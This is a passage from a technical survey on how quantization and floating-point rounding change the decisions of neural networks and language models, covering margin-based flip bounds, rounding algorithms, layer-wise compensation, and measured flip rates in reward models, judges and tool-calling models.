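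A sharper tail bound helps guarantee particular predictions, but it does little to tighten the bound on the overall flip rate. With the evenly spread margins above and the same cap of 1/2, the sub-Gaussian bound on that rate is 2.3%, compared with 2.6% for Chebyshev. If D is normal, about four in five flips come from inputs with margins below one standard deviation, where both bounds equal the cap.

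### The precision floor

*QuantiBias* is a benchmark for stereotypes in the answers of quantized language models. Ferrara uses a margin argument to explain why some behaviors survive quantization better than others. A model that declines to endorse a stereotype has a logit margin m in favor of declining, and rounding shifts m by an approximately normal amount with mean zero.

Let G be the length of the vector of slopes of the margin with respect to the weights. The shift has standard deviation A·G/(√3·2^b). Let q be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability d. For d of one in a million, q is 4.75. The flip probability is at most d exactly when m is at least q standard deviations, which gives a precision floor of

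b ≥ log₂(q·A·G/(√3·m)).

Halving the margin therefore requires one more bit. In the example layer, G is about 90.5. If the layer's weights lie between −0.16 and 0.16, a margin of 1 requires 5.3 bits, rounded up to 6, and a margin of 0.1 requires 8.6 bits, rounded up to 9.

D_j is only approximately normal, because it is a sum of bounded errors. Ferrara uses the Berry-Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of a sum of independent terms can be from normal. The bound is 0.56 times the sum of the terms' mean absolute cubes, divided by the cube of D_j's standard deviation. It is small when many weights contribute about equally.

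For the 8,192 equal terms in the example, the correction is 0.8%. That is acceptable for a target flip probability of 5%, but far too large for a target of one in a million. Reducing the correction to one in a million would take more than 500 billion equal terms.

Under the uniform model, replacing q with √(2·ln(1/d)) gives a sub-Gaussian floor that avoids the problem. When d is one in a million, this value is 5.26 instead of 4.75. The floor rises by only 0.15 bits, and the example still needs 6 and 9 bits. Using Chebyshev's inequality instead would add 7.2 bits. For a deep network, all three versions depend on the first-order approximation.

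Ferrara also bounds the worst case. If rounding moves each weight by at most Δ/2, the margin shifts, to first order, by at most Δ/2 times the sum of the absolute slopes. In the example, keeping this worst-case shift smaller than the margin takes 11 bits for a margin of 1 and 14 bits for a margin of 0.1, about five more than the probabilistic bound requires. No single bit width is guaranteed to preserve every behavior, because some margins may be too small for either bound.

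By this argument, as rounding gets coarser, behaviors with narrow margins should change first, while those with wide margins, such as refusing plainly harmful requests, should barely change. If margins are spread smoothly around zero, halving the rounding step roughly halves the number of changed decisions. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the net change in a behavior's overall rate falls to about a quarter.

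Ferrara's own data are not enough to determine whether this law holds. As precision falls from 5.2 to 1.1 bits per weight, the model's noise scale should grow about 17-fold. Over that range, the share of answers labeled stereotyped rose from 4.2% to 7.8% with one language model as the judge, but stayed between 24% and 27% with another. Ferrara treats the first result as consistent with the theory rather than as evidence for it, because three measurements cannot confirm a curve and the small-noise approximation does not apply at the lowest precision.

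### Nearest rounding is not random

For fixed weights and a fixed grid, nearest rounding always gives the same errors, so whether the prediction for a given input flips is also fixed, and there is no probability to bound. The uniform model introduces randomness by replacing each weight's actual position between two grid points with a random one. This is a modeling assumption, not a property of the rounding algorithm.

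The assumption is often reasonable when the step is small compared with the spread of the weights. It becomes less accurate as the grid gets coarser, because the errors start to depend on the weights. If the weights of a linear layer look like draws from a normal distribution and the grid includes zero, rounding shrinks the margin by 1.4% on average with a step of two standard deviations, and by 22% with a step of three. If the step is more than twice the largest absolute weight, every weight rounds to zero, all the logits tie, and D_j is exactly −m_j.

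Even with a fine grid, the rounding errors may line up with the features of a particular input. Computing the largest output error for a given rounding is NP-hard even for two layers. A probabilistic guarantee requires deliberately introducing randomness.

Subtractive dither is one way to make the uniform model of rounding error exactly true, and *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) uses it as the main case where the model holds exactly. The method draws a number u uniformly from an interval one grid step wide, adds it to the weight, rounds the sum to the nearest grid point, and then subtracts u. The resulting error is uniform and independent of the weight. The device that runs the model needs the same u, and the grid has to extend far enough that no weight falls outside its range. Subtracting u also moves the weights off the grid, which loses some of the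 convenience of low-precision arithmetic.

Stochastic rounding, which is simpler, rounds a weight up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original weight. A weight 30% of the way from one grid point to the next goes up with probability 0.3. The error can be almost a full step, but it always lies in a range of width Δ, so by Hoeffding's lemma its variance proxy is Δ²/4. This equals e² with e = Δ/2. With a step of 0.01 and independent draws, the example layer therefore again requires a margin of 2.91 for 1,000 classes and a failure probability of one in a million, compared with 1.68 for dither.

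These guarantees apply to a linear layer and an input chosen before the random draws used in rounding. The probability is over those draws.

### Rounding that corrects itself

Rounding each weight separately does not use later errors to cancel earlier ones. In *Post-Training Quantization for Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Zhang, Zhou and Saab (2022) analyze greedy path-following quantization (GPFQ), an algorithm that does so using m calibration inputs.

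GPFQ quantizes the weights feeding into a unit one at a time, in order. It tracks the error that the weights rounded so far have caused in the unit's output on each calibration input. It then rounds the next weight to the grid point that makes this error as small as possible. This amounts to adding a correction to the weight and rounding the result to the nearest grid point.

The rounding is still deterministic, so the probability in the theorem has to come from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues assume that the calibration data is random. For each feature, its m values across the calibration inputs form a vector X_t. These vectors are independent, have length at most r, and are spread out enough that the average squared cosine of the angle between X_t and any fixed direction is at least c². If the unit has N incoming weights, none larger than the largest grid point, then

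(total squared error over the m inputs) ≤ r²Δ²·ln(N)/c²

with probability at least 1 − (2 + 1/√(1 − c²))/N².

The proof applies a version of Chernoff's method to the squared length of the running error. Each rounding step adds at most a fixed amount to the squared length, while the correction removes the part of the error that points along X_t. The two effects balance, so the error stops growing except for a logarithmic term. With independent rounding, the expected squared error grows in proportion to N.

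The theorem bounds output error, but for a last layer it also implies that predictions on the calibration inputs stay the same when their margins are large enough. In the example layer, consider the case of 32 calibration inputs, with every feature an independent random sign. With a step of 0.01, the theorem limits the change in each logit on each input to 0.92, so by the m/2 condition, every prediction with a margin above 1.85 stays the same. For 1,000 classes, the union bound gives a failure probability of at most about 0.018%.

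For the same inputs and failure probability, stochastic rounding requires a margin of 2.79 and dither requires 1.61, so the GPFQ theorem offers no clear advantage at this size. It does offer one in wider layers; with 16,384 features, GPFQ's margin rises only to 1.99, while dither's doubles to 3.2. However, GPFQ's margin grows in proportion to the number of calibration inputs, because the theorem bounds the total error over all of them and all of that error could fall on one input. With 100 inputs in the original layer, the margin reaches 5.8.

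GPFQ does better in experiments than such figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the original accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 4 bits per weight. But the theorem covers only a single layer and the calibration inputs, so the evidence for multilayer networks and new inputs is experimental.

*SPFQ* (2023) handles deep networks by combining the running correction with stochastic rounding. Its error bound covers the whole network, with the probability taken over the random rounding. Each layer contributes an error proportional to the step and to the square root of m times the logarithm of the layer's width.

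The later layers then multiply this error. In the simplest case, the factor for each layer is at least its width times its largest weight. For the earlier three-layer network with width 1,000 and roughly random weights, that is about 230 per layer, compared with a spectral norm of 3. The bound therefore grows with depth even faster than the perturbation lemma's bound, and the margin needed to guarantee agreement would be enormous.

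### When compensation makes the error larger

Many quantization methods also try to correct errors across layers. Quantizing the first layer introduces errors into the second layer's inputs. Layer-wise compensation adjusts the second layer's weights before rounding, so that the layer's output on these inputs is as close as possible to the original network's output. A strength α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the adjustment to apply.

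Guo (October 2026) proves that, for linear networks of any depth, this compensation does not increase the final error on average over the rounding. The theorem assumes that the rounding uses dither on an unbounded grid, that the compensation strengths are fixed in advance, and that there is enough varied calibration data for the adjustments to be well defined.

The smallest case has two layers with one weight each, W_1 and W_2. If the input is x and each rounding error has variance V, the mean squared error of the output is

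x²V·((1 − α)²W_2² + W_1² + V).

With both weights and the input equal to 1 and V = 0.01, full compensation reduces this from 0.0201 to 0.0101 by removing the first layer's error but not the second's.

The guarantee no longer holds when the rounding errors are fixed rather than random. The first layer's error might raise the output while the second layer's lowers it by nearly the same amount. Compensating for the first error then leaves the second uncancelled. This can happen in a network with two layers of one weight each, and Guo uses such an example to refute a published guarantee that was meant to hold for any rounding errors.

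This can also happen when both errors have mean zero. Suppose the inherited error and the new one are both +1 or both −1, with equal probability, and the output error is their difference. The two errors cancel exactly, so removing one through compensation leaves an output error of +1 or −1. The theorem requires the new error to have mean zero given the earlier ones. The flip bound for a noisy linear layer relied on the same condition when its errors arrived one after another.

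A limited grid causes a different failure. Guo gives an example with grid points 0, 1, 2 and 3, where one weight should be 4 but is cut off at 3. The error in a neighboring weight happens to offset part of this. Correcting the neighbor raises the mean squared error from 0.625 without compensation to 1.375 with full compensation, even though the rounding uses dither. The lowest error, 0.575, occurs at a compensation strength of 0.2.

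ReLUs can break the guarantee in two further ways. First, noise may switch a unit on or off, which makes the effect of an error nonlinear. Second, even if no unit switches, the adjustment is a compromise across all calibration inputs, so it can move error from inputs where a unit is off and the error is harmless to inputs where the unit is on.

Compensation can still help in practice. On two language models with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, Guo found that compensation with a fixed strength of one half beat uncompensated rounding for every model, text and random draw tested. But no rule for choosing the strength consistently beat a layer-wise rule, and a strength that lowered the loss on the data used to choose it did not reliably lower the loss on new text.

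Guo's theorems also compare mean squared errors, not predictions. A smaller mean squared error in D_j lowers a Chebyshev-type bound on flips, but the number of flips can rise. Suppose one method moves every D_j by 0.5, and another moves it by 2 in 5% of cases and leaves it unchanged in the rest, with the direction random for both. The second method has the smaller mean squared error, 0.20 compared with 0.25, but at a margin of 1 it flips the prediction in 2.5% of cases, while the first never does.

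## Flips measured in quantized reward models and language models

Anyone with both a model and its rounded copy can count the flips by running them on the same inputs. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, did this for reward models, which score answers to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train language models, filter training data and choose the best of several candidate answers. These uses usually depend on which of two answers scores higher.

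A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. If two answers score 3.2 and 1.7, the model ranks the first higher, with a margin of 1.5. The comparison is a two-class classification, and rounding flips the result if it reverses the order of the scores.

### Many flips, little change in accuracy

The study covers eight reward models from the Skywork and GRM families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It compares each 16-bit original with 4-bit copies. INT4-RTN rounds each weight to the nearest point on an even grid, and NF4 and FP4 use uneven grids. GPTQ, like GPFQ, adjusts later weights to offset earlier rounding errors. The two GRM models have no GPTQ copy, which leaves 30 combinations of model and method. The test set, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled.

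| Model and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 88.41% | 88.38% | 60 | 59 | 3.99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 88.41% | 84.19% | 200 | 74 | 9.18% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 87.54% | 82.58% | 258 | 110 | 12.33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, INT4-RTN | 93.20% | 92.86% | 50 | 40 | 3.02% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPTQ | 95.08% | 94.97% | 18 | 15 | 1.11% |

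Between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions flipped. The change in accuracy reflects only the difbetween the number of flips from right to wrong and the number from wrong to right. With NF4, Llama-3.2-1B lost 60 correct decisions and gained 59, so 119 decisions changed but accuracy fell by only one pair in 2,985, or 0.03 points. Such close cancellation is unusual. In all 24 Skywork combinations, more decisions went from right to wrong than the reverse, as expected for models that start out mostly right.

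Larger models flipped less often. With NF4, the flip rate fell from 6.83% for Qwen3-0.6B to 1.21% for Qwen3-8B. The spread of the margin changes also fell, from 34% to 10% of the spread of the margins.

Flips are much more common when a model chooses among many candidates, because the best few often have nearly equal scores. Given 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 math problems, Llama-3.2-1B and its NF4 copy chose different solutions on 50.3% of problems. About a third of these disagreements involved an exact tie for the top score. The chosen solutions gave different final answers on only 4.5% of problems.

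A score can also stay nearly flat when errors do not cancel. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested language models that handle customer requests by calling software tools. In a telecom simulation, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that named a tool outside its list from 19.5% to 38.3%. Its success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the model had time to recover. If only successes with at most two failed calls count, the gap between the original and the rounded model grows from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

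### Too many predicted flips

To predict flips from margins, Shewale and colleagues treat the change D in the margin as a normal variable with mean zero. Let σ be the standard deviation of D across comparisons. A decision with margin m then flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. The formula gives 16% at a margin of σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.13% at 3σ. They estimated σ on about half of the RewardBench pairs and tested the formula on the other half.

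Flips did concentrate near ties. Between 89% and 100% of them had margins below 2σ, depending on the combination. For Qwen3-8B with NF4, only 7% of comparisons had margins that small, and every flip was among them.

The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. For NF4 and INT4-RTN, the held-out predictions were between 1.3 and 2.5 times the observed rates. For Llama-3.2-1B with NF4, for example, the formula predicted a flip rate of 7.3%, and the observed rate was 3.8%.

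It is tempting to treat a formula that errs on the safe side 30 times out of 30 as an upper bound. But the total flip rate depends very little on the tail of D. Suppose that margins near zero have a constant density r, and that D is symmetric and has the same distribution at every margin. A negative value of D flips all the margins from 0 up to |D|, and D is negative half of the time, so

flip rate = r·mean(|D|)/2.

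The mean of |D| is 0.80σ for a normal variable and 0.71σ for a Laplace variable with the same σ, so the normal formula would predict 13% too many flips in total for the Laplace variable. At a margin of 5σ, however, the Laplace variable flips the decision about 1,500 times as often as the formula predicts. With a heavier tail, the formula can overestimate the total number of flips and still greatly underestimate flips among the decisions that look safest.

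This effect is too small to account for a predicted rate twice the observed one, and Shewale and colleagues don't explain the rest of the gap. Rounding may change the score difference less when two answers are nearly tied. If the standard deviation of D were σ/2 near ties and larger elsewhere, the formula would predict twice as many flips as occur. If the standard deviation were instead larger near ties, the formula would predict too few.

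The excess is also uneven within a single model. On held-out comparisons for Llama-3.2-1B with NF4, the formula predicted 86 flips among decisions that were originally right, and 41 occurred. Among decisions that were originally wrong, it predicted 42, and 49 occurred. The prediction was too high overall but too low for the second group, so Shewale and colleagues call the formula a heuristic for the total rate and not a bound for individual comparisons.

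### Generative judges

A generative judge is an ordinary language model that takes both answers in one prompt and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. Its margin is the difference between the logits of "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers. This margin is closer to a classifier's logit margin than a difference between two reward scores is. For these judges, the formula is not reliably conservative even for the total.

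| Judge and method | Margins below 2σ | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 | 22.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, INT4-RTN | 33.3% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B, NF4 | 48.0% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, INT4-RTN | 54.5% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 | 80.7% | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, INT4-RTN | 89.9% | 23.6% | 37.6% |

The formula predicts too few changed decisions in two of the six cases. The first error is small, but in the second case, rounding changed more than a third of the judge's decisions, while the formula predicted less than a quarter.

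Shewale and colleagues attribute the shortfall to flips at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where normal noise would cause almost none. A sub-Gaussian bound with variance proxy σ² would allow at most 1.1% of comparisons to flip at 3σ and four in a million at 5σ. Wide margins cannot fully explain the shortfall for Qwen2.5-3B, because only 10.1% of its comparisons had margins above 2σ. Even if all of these had flipped, the total would still be about 4 points below the observed rate. The formula must also give too low a flip rate near ties, perhaps because the noise is larger there or does not have mean zero.

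Ferrara's precision floor depends on the same normal tail. The results above are a good reason to check that tail before relying on such a floor for a language model that acts as a judge.

### Does rounding lower the margin?

The normal formula assumes that rounding raises a margin as often as it lowers it. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this on compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models, including some with Gaussian noise in the weights. The decision here is which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Among tokens where the top logit led the runner-up by less than 1, the gap shrank in 50.4% of cases in the median copy. When the flip-rate formula used measured values for the density r and the mean of |D|, observed flips were between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction, depending on the text.

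A smaller model gave a different result. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) rounded the weights of a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among named options, then fitted a straight line relating the margins after rounding to those before. The slope stayed close to 1, so the margins fell by a roughly constant amount rather than in proportion to their size. The drop was 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. The scatter around the line had a standard deviation of 1.30 at 4 bits and 2.47 at 3 bits.

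Such a shift matters most for wide margins. For a margin of two standard deviations, normal noise with mean zero gives a flip probability of 2.3%. With the measured shift, the probability is 4.8% at 4 bits and 6.7% at 3 bits. Even with the shift included, the fitted line predicted too few flips. It predicted 4.2% at 4 bits and 13.7% at 3 bits, but the observed rates were 5.4% and 15.3%.

Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how they measure the margin. Felicio measures the gap to the original runner-up, while Khan and Tiwari use the gap to whichever rival is strongest after rounding. If three rivals are tied and each logit moves independently with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the highest of the three rises by 0.85 on average. The logit margin therefore falls on average even though every pairwise difference D_j has mean zero.

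The flip bound already allows for this, because it treats each rival separately and adds up the probabilities. The encoder's downward shift thus breaks any formula that treats the change in the logit margin as zero-mean noise, but Khan and Tiwari's data cannot show whether it also breaks the zero-mean assumption for each D_j. They also capped margins at about 9.2, and a margin at the cap can only fall.

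Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs Under Parallel Decoding*, describe a similar effect in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in a text in a flexible order. They reduced both the weights and the values passed between layers to 4 bits, so weight noise is only part of the disturbance. In one model, the gap between the two largest logits shrank by 26%, while the overall spread of the logits hardly changed. They attribute the smaller gap to noise that pulls the top logit toward the rest and raises the strongest of its many competitors.

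Reward models compare only two scores, so a shift in their margin needs another explanation. Shewale and colleagues measured this shift on 3,780 comparisons between a correct math solution and a persuasive wrong one. INT4-RTN lowered the correct solution's average margin in all seven models tested, with the largest drop, 1.47σ, in Qwen3-0.6B. Nearly all of that drop came from a proportional shrinkage of 41%.

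Shrinkage alone never flips a decision. For example, margins of 1 and 10 would shrink to 0.59 and 5.9, and both decisions would survive. The average loss is 2.3, so subtracting it from every margin would wrongly predict that the first decision flips. The mean shift b in the flip bound therefore has to be the shift for the decision in question.

The shift also has no predictable sign. On the same comparisons, NF4 lowered the average margin by 0.78σ in Qwen3-1.7B and raised it by 1.38σ in Qwen3-8B. Adding a slope and an offset to the normal formula improved its held-out predictions in only 17 of the 30 combinations. For Qwen3-0.6B with INT4-RTN, it raised the predicted number of right-to-wrong flips from 216 to 268, further from the 171 that occurred.

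Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding mostly affects tool calls in which the wrong tool was already a close second. Only 3 of the rounded model's 1,646 calls to tools outside its list named a tool that the original model never wrongly called, which supports this explanation. But noise symmetric about zero corrects narrow mistakes as well as causing them. For the error rate to double, either narrowly correct calls must far outnumber narrowly wrong ones, or the rounding must favor the wrong tools.

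The logs do not include token probabilities, so the margin explanation remains untested. A high initial error rate does not by itself predict the damage. A second Gemma model started with almost the same share of wrong-tool calls, 19.3%, but that share rose only to 23.1%.

### Ranking decisions and assigning probabilities

Within a single model, the margin predicts well which decisions will flip. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped decision had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.927 for the reward models on RewardBench, and 0.987 and 0.939 for the two diffusion models. For the encoder, it was 0.99 at 8 bits, 0.91 at 4 bits and 0.78 at 3 bits.

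These figures are not evidence that the noise is normal. Dividing every margin by the same σ and applying Φ does not change the order of the decisions, so any formula in which the risk falls as the margin grows gives the same AUC.

The noise scale helps when comparing different systems. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) studies vector search, which finds the stored items most similar to a query. Across 24 configurations, a score that combined margins with an estimated error scale predicted flip rates better than a margin statistic alone.

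Counting flips in a calibration sample estimates the flip rate on familiar data better than the normal formula does. With 200 RewardBench pairs for calibration, the counted rate was off by 0.99 points on average, and the formula by 2.35. When Shewale and colleagues moved from RewardBench to the adversarial math comparisons, the formula did better, with an average error of 0.59 points compared with 3.40 for the RewardBench flip rate, because it uses the margins of the new decisions, or how close each one is to a tie. A logistic curve fitted to the margins had an error of 0.33 points, so the advantage comes from using margins and not from the normal curve's shape.

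The flip rate of Khan and Tiwari's encoder varied with the data. Rounding to 4 bits flipped 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training data, where the median margin was 5.7. It flipped 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where the median margin was 0.7.

The best evidence for a normal curve comes from the diffusion models. For each of two models, Xu and colleagues ran the original and rounded versions on the same partly filled texts and compared about 100,000 token choices. When the margin was below 0.1, 47% and 51% of choices flipped, close to the half expected from noise with no preferred direction. A normal curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points across margins. But they fitted the curve's scale to the same flips, and only about 1% and 3% of all choices flipped, so the small average error does not rule out a much heavier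 tail at wide margins.

For the reward models, there is direct evidence that σ² is too small to be the variance proxy. If a variable's proxy equals its variance, comparing the λ⁴ terms in the sub-Gaussian definition shows that mean(D⁴) is at most 3σ⁴, the value for a normal variable. The excess kurtosis, mean(D⁴)/σ⁴ − 3, therefore cannot be positive. After removing a fitted slope and offset, Shewale and colleagues report excess kurtosis from 0.6 to 4.9 across all 16 combinations of a reward model with NF4 or INT4-RTN, compared with 3 for a Laplace variable.

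Two quantized copies of Llama-3.2-1B show that a smaller σ does not guarantee fewer flips. In a larger set of 6,765 comparisons that includes the adversarial ones, σ was 1.21 with GPTQ and 1.28 with INT4-RTN, but GPTQ flipped 5.2% of decisions and INT4-RTN flipped 4.0%. About 11% of GPTQ's flips had margins above 2σ, compared with 3% for INT4-RTN. With normal noise and evenly spread margins, the share would be 2%.

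A larger proxy might still work, but these experiments cannot establish how large it should be, because a calibration set of 1,500 comparisons can easily miss the rare deviations that determine its size. Because the rounding is not random, a "2% flip probability" here means only that about 2% of comparisons with similar margins flip.

Felicio proves, without any assumption about the noise, that compression can flip a decision only if the total variation between the original and compressed models' class probabilities is at least half the gap between the original top two probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and no single probability can change by more than this amount. The condition is similar to the m/2 condition for logits. It held at all 2.76 million flipped tokens that Felicio checked.

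Averaging over tokens turns this into a bound on the total flip rate. For any threshold h, the flip rate is at most the share of tokens with a probability gap below h, plus 2/h times the average total variation. This bound holds for any compression method, but the observed flip rate was typically 16% of it.

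## Floating-point arithmetic as weight noise

Even if its weights are stored exactly, a classifier does not compute its logits exactly, because computers round the result of almost every multiplication and addition. Most computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Larger numbers are spaced farther apart, so the rounding error is bounded relative to the size of the result. Rounding an exact result r to the nearest floating-point number gives r(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u, the unit roundoff.

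FP32, the 32-bit format, has u = 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats. FP16 has u = 2^−11, and bfloat16, which has three fewer significant bits but a wider range, has u = 2^−8, or about 0.004.

### Moving the errors into the weights

A logit is a sum of n products W_i·h_i. Suppose that a computer adds them from left to right. Each product picks up one factor 1 + δ from its own multiplication and another from every addition it passes through. The first product passes through all n − 1 additions, so it collects n factors. If 1 + θ_i stands for all the factors attached to product i, then

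computed logit = Σ_i W_i(1 + θ_i)·h_i.

The right-hand side is the exact logit of a layer with slightly different weights, so the arithmetic error is equivalent to weight noise E_i = W_i·θ_i. In numerical analysis, the backward error of a computed result is the smallest relative change in the data that would explain it. Multiplying the backward error by a condition number, which measures how sensitive the result is to such changes, gives an approximate bound on the error in the output.

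In the worst case, every rounding error has size u and the same sign. If nu is below 1, |θ_i| is at most nu/(1 − nu), which is close to nu when nu is small. For n = 4,096 in FP32, that is 0.00024. In bfloat16, nu is 16, so the formula no longer applies. The product (1 + u)^n could reach 8.6 million, which makes the worst-case bound too large to be useful.

### From n to √n

Nicholas Higham and Théo Mary replaced n with √n in 2019 by treating the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum:

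ln(1 + θ) = Σ_k ln(1 + δ_k).

Each term is at most u/(1 − u) in size, and its mean is at most u²/(1 − u). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sum strays from its mean. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2),

|θ| ≤ exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1,

which is close to λ√n·u when that quantity is small. Bhola and Duraisamy (2024), in *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, solve for the λ that a given confidence requires. For 99%, it is about 3.26.

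| Format, n = 4,096 | nu | √n·u | Limit on θ at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00024 | 0.0000038 | 0.000012 |
| FP16 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.11 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 0.25 | 1.41 |

The 0.25 for bfloat16 corresponds to λ = 1, where the guaranteed probability is below zero, so it indicates only a scale and is not a guarantee. At 99% confidence, the bound allows a weight to more than double. Both figures assume that the computer rounds every partial sum to bfloat16, but GPUs usually keep the running sum in a wider format and round only the final result.

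The 99% also applies to only one weight. To cover all 4.1 million weights in a last layer with 4,096 features and 1,000 classes, the union bound raises λ to 6.4. In FP32, the limit on θ is then 0.000024, a tenth of the worst-case limit. If every weight has size 0.05 and every feature has size 1, rounding can shrink the gap between two logits by at most 0.010, compared with 0.10 in the worst case.

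This bound still allows all the θ_i in a row to shift the logit in the same direction. The variance proxy for independent weight errors does not apply to the θ_i, because products that pass through the same additions share rounding errors. But the individual rounding errors may be independent. To first order, each addition changes the logit by its rounding error δ times the partial sum at that point. If these errors are independent, the logit's error has variance proxy u² times the sum of the squared partial sums, plus a small term for the multiplications.

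If all the products have the same sign and size, the partial sums grow steadily, and the error has a scale of √(n/3)·u relative to the sum of the absolute products. If their signs are random, the partial sums stay small and the scale is about 0.7u, however large n is. In the example layer with random signs, the flip bound requires a margin of 0.00006 in FP32 for a 1% failure probability, and 3.8 when every partial sum is rounded to bfloat16.

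### When rounding errors are predictable

Suppose a computer adds 4,096 ones in bfloat16. It counts correctly to 256, but beyond that the format contains only even numbers. The next sum, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256, so the total stays there. Every later rounding error is also exactly −1, so the errors are neither independent nor zero on average, and the final sum is 94% too small.

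Much smaller biases matter too. Bhola and Duraisamy allow ln(1 + δ) to have a nonzero mean μ, which adds n|μ| to the exponent of the bound. For n = 4,096, a bias of only u/64 per operation adds 64u, which equals √n·u. Their bound also uses Bernstein's inequality to account for the variance of the errors, but no concentration inequality can remove a bias.

Stochastic rounding, the random method used earlier for stored weights, fixes the problem because its errors average to zero. At 256, adding one gives 258 half of the time and 256 otherwise. The total for the 4,096 ones is correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 200, or 5% of the total.

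These errors are still not independent. The total so far determines how wide the gaps are, and hence how large the next error can be. But whatever happened earlier, the next error has mean zero. This property, called mean independence, is the same condition that allowed errors to arrive one after another in a noisy linear layer. If each error has mean zero given the earlier ones and size at most c_k, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives

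P(|sum of the errors| ≥ λ√(c_1² + … + c_n²)) ≤ 2·exp(−λ²/2).

Connolly, Higham and Mary used mean independence in 2021 to prove the √n bound for stochastic rounding. Their bound replaces the unit roundoff u with 2u, because the error can be almost the full gap between adjacent floating-point numbers instead of half of it. For rounding to nearest, mean independence remains an assumption about the data.

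### Rounding through a whole network

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, extend the argument to deep networks. They show that the computed output equals the exact output of a network in which every layer's weights have changed slightly. For a layer with n inputs, the relative change is at most about

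(λ√n + ℓ/κ)·u.

Here ℓu is an upper bound on the relative error in computing the activation function, and κ is the function's condition number, the ratio of the relative change in its output to the relative change in its input. The failure probability is at most 2·exp(−λ²/2) times the number of weights.

The activation term can be large. A tanh unit with an input of 5 has an output near 1 that hardly changes with the input, so κ is about 0.0009. With ℓ = 2, the value Beuzeville and colleagues found for tanh in their setup, ℓ/κ is about 2,200, far more than √4,096 = 64. They recommend more precision for activations in such flat regions. But the error in the unit's output is still only 2u. The backward error is large because a flat function needs a big change in its input to produce even a tiny change in its output.

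These limits on the weight changes let us apply the perturbation lemma for deep networks to floating-point arithmetic. In the earlier example of a three-layer network of width 1,000, the √n bound for FP32 holds for all three million weights with 99% probability when λ is about 6.4. The lemma then limits the change in the logits to about 0.12, so rounding cannot flip any prediction with a margin above 0.25. With the worst-case constant, the lemma still certifies predictions with margins above about 1.2. The lemma is very loose, but FP32 errors are small enough for it to be useful, although it cannot certify any prediction if every partial sum is rounded to bfloat16.

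Beuzeville and colleagues compared FP32 results with those in FP64, the 64-bit format, and estimated the backward error. For one-layer networks with positive random weights, the √n bound followed the measured errors almost exactly. It was too pessimistic for weights centered on zero and for networks trained to recognize images of clothing. They used λ = 1, so the bound's curves show how the error grows but are not guarantees.

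For weights centered on zero, they adapt a later theorem by Higham and Mary that replaces √n with a constant c, in line with the 0.7u above for random signs. They estimate c at about 2.5 by assuming that normally distributed weights stay within two standard deviations, but about 5% of such weights fall outside that range. In a layer of 250,000 weights, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, which raises c to almost 6.

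### Checking someone else's computation

Rounding bounds can also help a customer check whether a remote company ran the model they paid for or substituted a cheaper one. The customer can't rerun the model and require identical bits, because different machines round differently even when they run the same model. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the result of each operation falls within a tolerance. A dispute procedure narrows any disagreement to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

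For this purpose, a loose bound is a security problem, because a dishonest provider can alter results up to the tolerance. Yao and colleagues simulated providers who changed intermediate values in FP32 to flip a prediction. With worst-case tolerances, the attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 6% to 13% of cases, depending on how far the target word was from the top prediction. With the √n bound at λ = 4, they succeeded in 0.6% to 2.4%. For BERT-large, a text classifier, the success rate fell from 15–59% to zero.

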